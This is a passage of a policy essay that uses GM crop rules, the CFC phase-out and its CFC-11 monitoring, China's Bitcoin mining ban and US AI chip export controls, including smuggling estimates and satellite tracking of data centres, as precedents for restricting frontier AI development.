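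Farmers might have supported the industry if shops had been willing to buy modified crops. Insect-resistant maize pays mainly where the corn borer, a moth whose caterpillars eat the stalks, is a serious pest. Spain has a serious corn borer problem and planted roughly 100,000 hectares of the maize a year in the 2010s, far more than any other EU country. Organic farmers feared losing their label because of pollen from neighbouring fields. The halt also benefited growers of ordinary maize, because American exporters could not easily separate approved from unapproved varieties and lost nearly all their sales in Europe.

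Makers of insecticides and competing weedkillers stood to lose business to the new seeds, and several of the largest were European. Some were also developing modified crops, so their interests were mixed, but they had less reason than Monsanto to fight the restrictions. It is hard to know how much they influenced governments.

The industry's critics would also say that its crops were not very good. Ignacio Chapela, a microbial ecologist who had once worked for the Swiss company Sandoz, told Chemistry World that modified crops had not reduced the use of weedkillers and insecticides as promised. Maurice Moloney, head of the British research institute Rothamsted, said in the same article that they had. The dispute would have mattered more in Europe if shoppers had expected to share in the benefits.

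### How much of BASF moved

In January 2012 BASF stopped work on crops meant only for European fields, including the Amflora potato and a blight-resistant potato. The company blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians. It also moved the headquarters of its plant-science division from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina, and expected to cut 140 jobs in Europe. A month later, BASF (2012) announced that it would invest $33 million in research facilities near Raleigh.

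BASF kept laboratories in Ghent and Berlin, according to Spudman's *BASF moving subsidiary & stopping GM development* (2012), although Chemistry World reported that it was moving its research to the United States, and opponents of regulation often cite the case as proof that restricted research moves abroad. In the United States, the company was enlarging a centre in North Carolina, where it had had plant scientists since 1998. In 2016 it decided to cut about 350 of its 700 jobs in plant biotechnology research, and the cuts included 180 jobs in Europe and 140 in North America (BASF 2016). BASF therefore still had at least 180 such jobs in Europe four years after its supposed departure. It attributed the cuts to the cost and technical difficulty of the projects, and made many of them in the United States, which welcomed modified crops.

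Most of the work that Europe lost for good was the development of products for European farmers. BASF dropped its remaining applications for potatoes a year after the move (BASF 2013), and Monsanto withdrew most of its own applications to plant new crops in Europe that summer. These projects did not relocate, since a starch potato bred for European growers had no obvious American customers.

Meanwhile, the area planted with modified crops worldwide grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 170 million in 2012. These figures measure planting, and nobody can say how much more research companies would have funded if Europe had been an open market, though they would probably have funded somewhat more. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a weedkiller-resistant wheat developed for North America, partly because farmers there feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse their grain. A large market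 can therefore discourage research beyond its borders. The American limit on stem-cell funding had no such effect, because it removed one source of money but did not restrict future sales.

### The European law of 2026

Gene editing reopened the question of how the EU should regulate modified crops, because it can make small changes that might also arise by natural mutation, whereas older methods usually insert a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court nevertheless ruled that edited plants fell under the existing 2001 law on modified organisms. The European Commission proposed separate rules in July 2023, and the European Parliament adopted them on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026).

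The regulation covers "new genomic techniques", meaning targeted changes to a plant's own DNA and the insertion of genes from plants it could cross with. It divides the resulting plants into two categories.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | A limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | More extensive or complex changes |
| Before sale | Authorities verify that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and authorisation, as for other modified crops |
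| Labels | On seed only | On all products |
| National bans on planting | No | Yes |

Organic farmers may use neither. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, however small the change.

The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, according to the *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*. In autumn 2026 the Commission was still preparing the detailed rules, so it is too early to know whether any research will return.

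The law gave large seed companies much of what they wanted. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) described it as a model that Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva had long sought. They can still patent their plants, though not traits that occur in nature, and Parliament rejected amendments to limit seed patents further. Consumer groups objected that shoppers would not be able to recognise food from category 1 plants.

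Competition from abroad was one of the main arguments for the change. The governments said they wanted to reduce Europe's dependence on other countries and let its producers compete on equal terms (Calea Europeană, *Noi tehnici genomice*). Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through Parliament, spoke of "innovation, competitiveness, and food security" (WAM, *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, 2026). Edited crops such as low-gluten wheat and drought-tolerant maize were already on sale or in advanced development elsewhere.

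These are politicians' stated reasons, and competition alone cannot explain the timing, because American and Brazilian farmers had been growing modified crops since around the turn of the century and BASF had publicly moved its headquarters, yet Europe's governments responded in 2015 by making national bans easier. By 2026 the edits were also small enough for supporters to present them as ordinary breeding, and the industry had found allies. Thirty organisations from the food chain supported the law, including Copa-Cogeca, the main European farmers' lobby, and FoodDrinkEurope, which represents food manufacturers. In the 1990s the shops and many of the farmers had opposed the seed companies, which had almost no allies.

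The older restriction also still applies to the products that first prompted it. Crops with a gene from an unrelated species remain under the 2001 law, and each country can still forbid its farmers to plant them.

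## CFCs: a worldwide ban on a profitable product

American stem-cell scientists and European seed companies could turn to other rich countries that set no such limits. The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) eventually lost that option, because every government agreed to ban them. CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that are cheap to make and not poisonous. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow bubbles into insulating foam and clean electronic parts. But CFCs destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The ban covered production but not research, so it is a better test of whether governments can take a product off the market than of whether they can stop an investigation.

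### A few firms and a weak business

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, describe CFCs as a billion-dollar-a-year product with fewer than half a dozen major producers. The largest was the American company DuPont, which in the mid-1970s had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. By Olson's reasoning, so few firms should have found it easy to organise against regulation, and at first they did fight it.

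In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the ozone layer and release chlorine there. Chlorine breaks down ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but it asked Congress to wait two or three years for the research. A company spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

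Consumers reacted before Congress did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would remove CFCs from its sprays, and other large companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then banned most aerosol uses. European governments refused to do the same, and American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. They also had more factories than they needed to meet the remaining demand, so the real price of CFCs stayed flat for over a decade. By the mid-1980s the two main types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, earned DuPont little.

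### Why DuPont changed sides

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the rules beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped organise a lobby of producers and users against it. Soon afterwards new studies lowered the predicted loss of ozone to 2–4 per cent, the Reagan administration showed little interest in regulation, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. It supported the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that governments signed a year later, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

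Glas, of DuPont, wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's position had evolved with the best available evidence. This fits quite well with its 1988 decision to phase out CFCs. Early that March, DuPont was still telling senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month, an international panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and DuPont's managers agreed to a phase-out within a week.

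The evidence explains less of what happened in 1986, when scientists still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole. Aircraft measurements did not firmly link the hole to chlorine until 1987. DuPont's scientists calculated in 1986 that growing production would cause significant ozone loss, but they recommended only that production stop growing.

The threat of American rules had also returned. EPA officials said that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from building up, and DuPont's environmental manager thought strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. A purely American law would have hurt DuPont as the aerosol rules had, when its European rivals kept the customers that it lost. A treaty would bind those rivals too, and according to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont supported one only once American officials could assure it that the terms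 would not favour the Europeans. DuPont was in much the same position as a firm that would accept a limit on frontier training if its competitors had to accept it as well.

DuPont also expected to profit from substitutes, which would sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. At five times the price, a company needs only a fifth of the volume to keep the same revenue. Most customers could afford the higher price, because the gas was a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator, but they would not pay it while CFCs were on sale. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman in 1988, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" on price. The new chemicals also required difficult engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment, which would keep small producers out.

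According to a Greenpeace paper, Mostafa Tolba, who ran the United Nations Environment Programme during the negotiations, said the industry backed the treaty because CFCs no longer had patent protection and the replacements would be more profitable. The original patents had expired decades before 1986, so their loss is a weak explanation. New patents may have mattered more. A blog post, *lost in ozone again* (2011), reports that DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading substitute, in 1980 and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty.

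But profit cannot have been the whole reason. In 1982, substitutes would have been just as expensive and CFCs were already earning little, yet DuPont dropped its research into substitutes instead of lobbying for a ban. By 1986, however, it seemed likely to lose CFCs anyway, which made a slow worldwide phase-out with an expensive replacement the best result available to it. DuPont's statements cannot settle the matter, because it gave different explanations to different audiences (Smith 1998).

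The profits were also less certain than they had looked. Electronics firms, DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC customers, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. Small companies joined the search for substitutes. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* describes one, Petroferm, a Florida firm developing a new solvent. Congress taxed the extra income that producers earned as CFCs became scarce. It also limited HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand with HCFCs.

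### What the treaty offered and threatened

The Montreal Protocol at first required industrial countries only to freeze their use of CFCs in 1989 and halve it by the end of the century. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and two years later they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. The stages gave manufacturers time to design new refrigerators and let owners use the old ones until they wore out. Investors also knew from the schedule when the market for substitutes would arrive.

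To stop production from moving abroad, the treaty forbade members to buy CFCs from countries that had not joined, unless those countries could show that they kept to the same limits. It later also forbade members to sell CFCs to non-members or buy products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. A country that stayed outside could still make CFCs, but it could sell them only to other non-members, whose number shrank each year. Eventually all 198 eligible parties joined.

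Poorer countries used less than a fifth of the world's CFCs but expected to use many more, and they argued that rich countries had caused the problem. In 1990 the industrial countries agreed to pay for poorer countries' switch away from CFCs through a Multilateral Fund. They refused to make companies license the technology for making substitutes, so DuPont and its rivals kept control of it.

The payments have continued for more than 35 years, partly because HFCs, which were used as substitutes, strongly warm the climate even though they don't damage ozone. In 2016 governments agreed to phase them down too. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026 (KT Press, *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions*, 2026). The treaty's expert panel estimated that it would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029 (allAfrica, *Rwanda*,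 2026), but in November 2026 governments agreed on only $695 million (VietnamPlus, *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2*, 2026).

According to KT Press, the world has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The Antarctic ozone hole in 2026 was still the largest in a decade, but scientists blamed the weather and expect it to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

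### The secret return of CFC-11

Governments report their own CFC production, so they could lie or fail to notice an illegal factory. But the gas escapes and spreads through the whole atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. Scientists can then work out how much the world emitted in a year:

emissions = amount destroyed during the year + change in the amount in the air.

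Suppose the air holds 5,000 units of a gas and sunlight destroys 2 per cent of it, or 100 units, a year. If the total falls by only 50 units in a year, someone must have released 50 units. If the fall slows to 35, emissions have risen to 65.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) used this reasoning to expose a breach of the treaty. The decline of CFC-11 in the air had slowed by about half after 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25 ± 13 per cent. Changes in the movement of air high in the atmosphere might account for up to half of this, but not all, because the gap in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened too. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun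 to rise and fall together with other pollutants from eastern Asia.

In 2019, Rigby, Park and colleagues narrowed down the source by using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace polluted air back along the winds. They attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Their method could not identify which industry was responsible. Journalists and an environmental group had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and the authorities had closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

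The table gives the estimates in *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) from NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the two monitoring networks.

| CFC-11 emissions, gigagrams a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Peak years, from 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Much of the uncertainty in the world totals comes from uncertainty about how fast CFC-11 breaks down. An error in that rate would shift all three totals in the same direction, so the changes between them are more certain than the totals' error ranges suggest. The rise was 13 ± 7 and the fall was 17 ± 7. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30 per cent of the fall.

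The breach lasted about six years, from 2013 to 2019. Scientists did not publish the evidence until May 2018, but emissions then returned to their earlier level in little more than a year. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) think that enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall. China had strong reasons to act because the evidence was public and its government had signed the treaty.

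The monitoring stations could not locate the rest of the increase, however, and Chinese inspectors found far less illegal production than the measurements implied. Most of the new gas probably went into foam, from which it leaks slowly, so production may have averaged 25 to 100 gigagrams a year between 2013 and 2018. An offender could therefore sell a great deal before the stations detected it. In Becker's terms, the probability of conviction for any one factory may have stayed low, even though monitoring was almost certain to show that somebody was cheating.

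The unreported production still did little damage. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) estimates that it will delay ozone recovery by about a year worldwide and up to three years at the poles. It adds that gaps in monitoring make it impossible to know whether all of the unexpected emissions have stopped. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's emissions of CFC-12, a related gas, continued to fall.

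A legal exemption may do more harm than this crime did. The treaty lets companies use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), the exempt use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and about 3.6 per cent escapes, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions and the tropics by 6 to 11 years. Even when measurements reveal excess emissions, governments may not correct them. Air measurements indicated that 17.2 gigagrams of HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, were emitted in 2019, while countries' reports implied only 2.2. Governments were still discussing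 the discrepancy in November 2026.

A training run leaves no gas in the air, so inspectors would have to look for large computing sites by other means. Missing a small violation would also matter more than it did with CFCs, because ozone loss depends on total emissions. World emissions of CFC-11 peaked at about 350 gigagrams a year in the late 1980s, and the later rise of 13 gigagrams a year was under 4 per cent of that. Six years of undetected work on AI would defeat a law that had to stop the research completely, but not necessarily one meant only to delay it.

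### Whether another kind of AI could be the substitute

DuPont gave up CFCs partly because it had substitutes to sell. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to confine the most advanced AI research to one international body and ban it everywhere else, cites the switch from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent for moving to safer technology. It also cites unleaded petrol, which at first competed poorly with leaded petrol but improved once companies had a reason to work on it. Under the proposal, most current AI development could continue.

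The best argument for narrow AI as a substitute is that customers mostly want particular jobs done. Drug companies, for example, find Google DeepMind's AlphaFold useful because it predicts the shapes of proteins, even though it is not a general-purpose system. A ban on more general systems would leave AI firms with their engineers, data centres and existing models, and would push investment towards specialised products. The firms might do well out of these products. Chemical companies made a similar shift when they returned to CFC substitutes they had abandoned while a ban seemed unlikely.

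However, a refrigerator that uses a CFC substitute keeps food just as cold, whereas a narrow AI system lacks the range of abilities that makes a general one so valuable. One general model can write software, read contracts and plan experiments, so its developer need not build a new product for each market. Investors are paying for the prospect that such models will do a large part of all human work. The leading firms also have their greatest advantage in general models, and might lose it if thousands of smaller companies could compete in specialised ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the ozone treaty relied on scientific consensus and identifiable alternatives, while AI develops faster, involves more kinds of actors and offers more immediate competitive gains.

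A general model with better safeguards would be a closer equivalent to the new refrigerants, since it could do the same work at a higher price. But chemists could test a gas for chlorine before anyone sold it, and no comparable test exists for a system more capable than the people testing it. A narrow system can also be dangerous if it specialises in designing viruses.

Even an inferior substitute would weaken the opposition to a ban. If a firm expects to earn $100 billion from general AI and $60 billion from the permitted kind, a ban costs it $40 billion instead of the $100 billion it would lose without a substitute. The firm would still have a reason to oppose the ban, unlike DuPont, which by 1986 expected to earn more under the treaty than it was earning from CFCs.

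## Bitcoin mining and AI chips: restrictions on computing hardware

Air measurements exposed the illegal CFC factories, but a government that wants to restrict computing has to find the machines or keep them from reaching their buyers. China tried the first approach with Bitcoin mining in 2021, and the United States has tried the second with AI chips since 2022. Neither government set out to end machine-learning research, but mining and frontier training both use facilities with thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

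### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. In a process called mining, computers around the world compete to add the next batch of transactions to a shared record. They guess numbers until one computer finds a number that satisfies a rule, and the winner receives new bitcoins. Miners measure their computing power by hash rate, the number of guesses per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is 10^18 guesses per second.

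China dominated Bitcoin mining because it made most of the machines and had cheap coal and hydroelectric power. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put China's share of the world's hash rate at about 75 per cent in September 2019 and 46 per cent in April 2021. In May 2021 China's cabinet began ordering provinces to prepare to end mining, according to Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban*. Qinghai closed all its Bitcoin mines a month later and other provinces followed, citing environmental concerns. Miners could not block the order, so the case tests only whether they could evade it or move elsewhere.

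The world's hash rate roughly halved between May and early July 2021, and China's reported share fell to zero. But the world total had recovered by the end of the year and reached a record 248 EH/s by February 2022, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *China Emerges As Second-Largest Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite Ban*. The United States gained the most. Its share was about 17 per cent in April 2021, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts it at 37.84 per cent in January 2022.

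Bitcoin's rules help explain why the recovery was so fast. The software issues new coins at a nearly constant rate, about 900 a day in 2021, however many machines are mining. If 100 equal machines share 900 coins, each earns 9 a day. If the police switch off 50 of them, the software makes the guessing easier within a few weeks, and each of the other 50 earns 18. The ban therefore hardly changed the world's supply of new bitcoins, but it increased the income of every miner abroad and every miner in China who escaped notice.

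### The miners who stayed

China banned the whole sector in September 2021, yet its reported Bitcoin hash rate rose from zero to 30.47 EH/s that month, according to Forkast. By January 2022 it had 21.11 per cent of the world total, second only to the United States, according to Cambridge Judge Business School.

Nobody could have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge figures rely on location data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards, so a miner in China who hides their location is counted in another country. The researchers thought a "non-trivial share" of Chinese miners had probably continued in secret. These miners may have stopped hiding once they felt safe, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*.

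The reported zero for China was therefore too low, but mining did fall worldwide. Analysts estimate the world total from how quickly the network adds to its record, which does not depend on where miners say they are. Much of China's mining must have stopped that summer.

The latest estimate, from the mining-services company Luxor, put China's share of Bitcoin mining at 14.05 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025, behind the United States and Russia (Bitcoin News). Luxor combines data from mining pools with information on machine sales and software, and its results can change with the method (Particle.news, *China Reemerges as No. 3 Bitcoin Mining Power*). The analytics firm CryptoQuant estimates 15 to 20 per cent (Particle.news, *China Quietly Reclaims No. 3 Spot in Bitcoin Mining*). Machine sales also suggest a revival. The manufacturer Canaan earned 2.8 per cent of its revenue in China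 in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024 (Coinspeaker, *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*).

Luxor's percentage corresponds to about 145 EH/s, roughly twice what China had before the ban. Newer machines make far more guesses with the same electricity, so the industry has not necessarily doubled in size. Still, the ban has cut China's share from nearly half to between a seventh and a fifth for more than four years, though it delayed the growth of mining worldwide by only a few months.

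Bitcoin mining is unusually easy to move or hide because it can be divided into tiny parts. Ten thousand machines mine as many bitcoins in separate sheds as in one building. The same number of AI chips, scattered that way, could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time, because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data throughout the run.

### The American chip controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, and normally refused to grant one. The rules define the chips by their performance, so ordinary phone and laptop processors are exempt. They also cover the machines that make advanced chips and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. American officials wanted to slow a military and commercial rival. Research in China remained legal, and American laboratories could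 buy as many chips as they could afford.

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded by making slower versions for China that stayed within the limits. The department tightened the rules in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. In April 2025 the H20 began to require a licence too. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power.

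### How lobbying reopened the market

The tighter rule on the H20 lasted about three months. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, met President Trump and other policymakers, and in July 2025 he announced that the government had promised licences, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025).

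In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more capable chip, to approved Chinese customers. According to the Financial Express article *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the decision followed months of lobbying by Huang, who argued that keeping American companies out of China helped their Chinese competitors. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and the government would collect a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

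By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of the 3,444,160 Nvidia and AMD chips requested for export, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*. The approved chips would have had at least as much computing power as all the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer, to produce in 2026, because an H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100.

This is a clear case of erosion, and Nvidia's lobbying very likely contributed to it. How much it contributed is harder to judge, because Trump was also bargaining with China over trade, and officials worried that the controls were speeding up Chinese chip development (Tom's Hardware, *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). Nvidia also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never agreed (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

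The Chinese government then restricted imports of Nvidia's chips because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese ones. Around 600,000 H200s ended up waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

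A day earlier the United States had also tightened its rules. Until then, Chinese companies could generally rent computing power from data centres abroad. Since 19 November, data centres anywhere in the world have needed a licence to rent out large amounts of computing power on American chips to companies based in China. Congress was considering the AI Overwatch Act, which would let it block chip exports to China.

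The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rental rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue the following year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that the company had so many unfilled orders that its revenue would not suffer (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). If Kress is right, Nvidia loses little from the controls while other customers buy every chip it can supply. It would have much more reason to fight the controls if demand elsewhere weakened.

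### How many chips China obtained illegally

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one.

To make this estimate, Epoch AI first added up the chips in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and reduced the figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its best guess was that a quarter of the trade had been detected, but it allowed for anything from a tenth to four-fifths. If the known cases came to 100,000 chips, for instance, the total would be 400,000 at a detection rate of a quarter, 1 million at a tenth and 125,000 at four-fifths. The guess is based partly on detection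 rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to smuggling.

The second calculation multiplied the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each sold in a year. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The two results are not fully independent, because both used some of the same cases and news reports.

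Other estimates are of similar size and just as uncertain. For 2024 alone, the think tank CNAS (2025) estimated about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The table shows China's computing power at the end of 2025 across Epoch AI's range, in millions of H100-equivalents. The figures imply that China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million.

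| | Low estimate | Median | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Bought legally or made in China | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Smuggled share of the total | 19% | 35% | 57% |

These totals leave out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes it and gives a total of 2.8 million, which would make the smuggled share about 24 per cent. Smuggling has therefore been very important to China, although the smuggled chips made up only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

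Smugglers also respond to the law. During the three months in 2025 when Nvidia could not sell the H20 in China, dealers reportedly moved more than $1 billion of restricted chips into the country.

The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers. One of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The company is not a defendant. On 1 October the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026)). Taiwan indicted nine people in a separate case in September (Tom's Hardware, *California tech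 CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

The Californian indictment concerns shipments in 2023 and 2024. If the allegations are true, the buyers had the servers for about two years before anyone was arrested, which is a long time in AI research. The Californian defendant faces up to 20 years in prison, but *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a court sentenced a Chinese citizen to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips. One dealer in Epoch AI's records reportedly charged $103 million for chips with a list value of about $50 million. On Becker's reasoning, a small chance of a year in prison would not deter many people from a trade with that margin. The budget of the American agency that polices the trade is only a fraction of the trade's value, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis,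 2026).

### Finding the data centres

Customs officers can easily miss chips that fit in a suitcase, but a frontier training run needs a building large enough to see in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows one such site in Inner Mongolia. Workers began to clear the land in October 2023. In June 2025, satellite images showed fans turning on the roof of the first finished building, a sign that it was operating. By August 2026, the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Another site in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may be using, has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026)).

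Sites of this size matter for a limit on training compute. The Huawei site could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks if its chips do useful work 40 per cent of the time. A developer limited to 1,000 such chips would need almost eight years.

Analysts estimate a site's power mainly from its cooling equipment, and they can be wrong by a factor of two. According to TechSpot, about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered by November 2025 was in places that no news report or database mentioned. But because a few companies make nearly all the chips, researchers can estimate this gap by subtracting the chips they have located from the chips delivered, much as atmospheric scientists compared CFC emissions with reported production.

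Huawei also had no reason to hide. It began construction with an official ceremony, and the local government publishes announcements about the buildings. A developer breaking the law would be more careful, and might put the chips in a building that already had a large power supply. Satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, so enforcing a cap would also require inspectors or records from the operator.

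### Chinese models under the controls

In 2026, the best Chinese models were about two to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the test. Since 2023, the average lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has been seven months, ranging from four to 14 (Epoch AI). The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. An American government centre put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and thought the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes, however, that independent measurements showed a fairly constant gap.

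In the most recent comparison, the engineer Sebastian Raschka measured how long after the first closed model with an equal score each open-weight model was released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released by the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

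Such comparisons may make the followers look closer than they are. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi thought an earlier Moonshot model did better on tests than in practical use and was probably six months behind. Zvi also pointed out that a month's lag matters more when the field is moving faster.

Chinese developers have complained about chips for years. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. Lin said serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to research. A chip shortage may therefore slow research more than sales. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent,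 said the rental rule of November "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. These companies have a reason to emphasise the harm because they would like the controls lifted, but they also have investors to reassure.

Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* attributes Chinese developers' focus on efficiency partly to the controls, which left them short of chips. Many Chinese models use only the parts of the network that a question needs, an approach known as mixture of experts. DeepSeek's most capable system cost an average of $0.04 per task on one set of tests, compared with $2.75 for Anthropic's Fable. The price difference also reflects thinner profit margins, and American developers use many of the same techniques.

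Chinese developers also learn from American models directly. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies said Chinese companies had extracted capabilities from advanced American models. Developers can do this by training a new model on an existing model's answers, which takes much less computing than developing the same abilities independently. Zvi thought copying explained part of Moonshot's success, but far from all of it.

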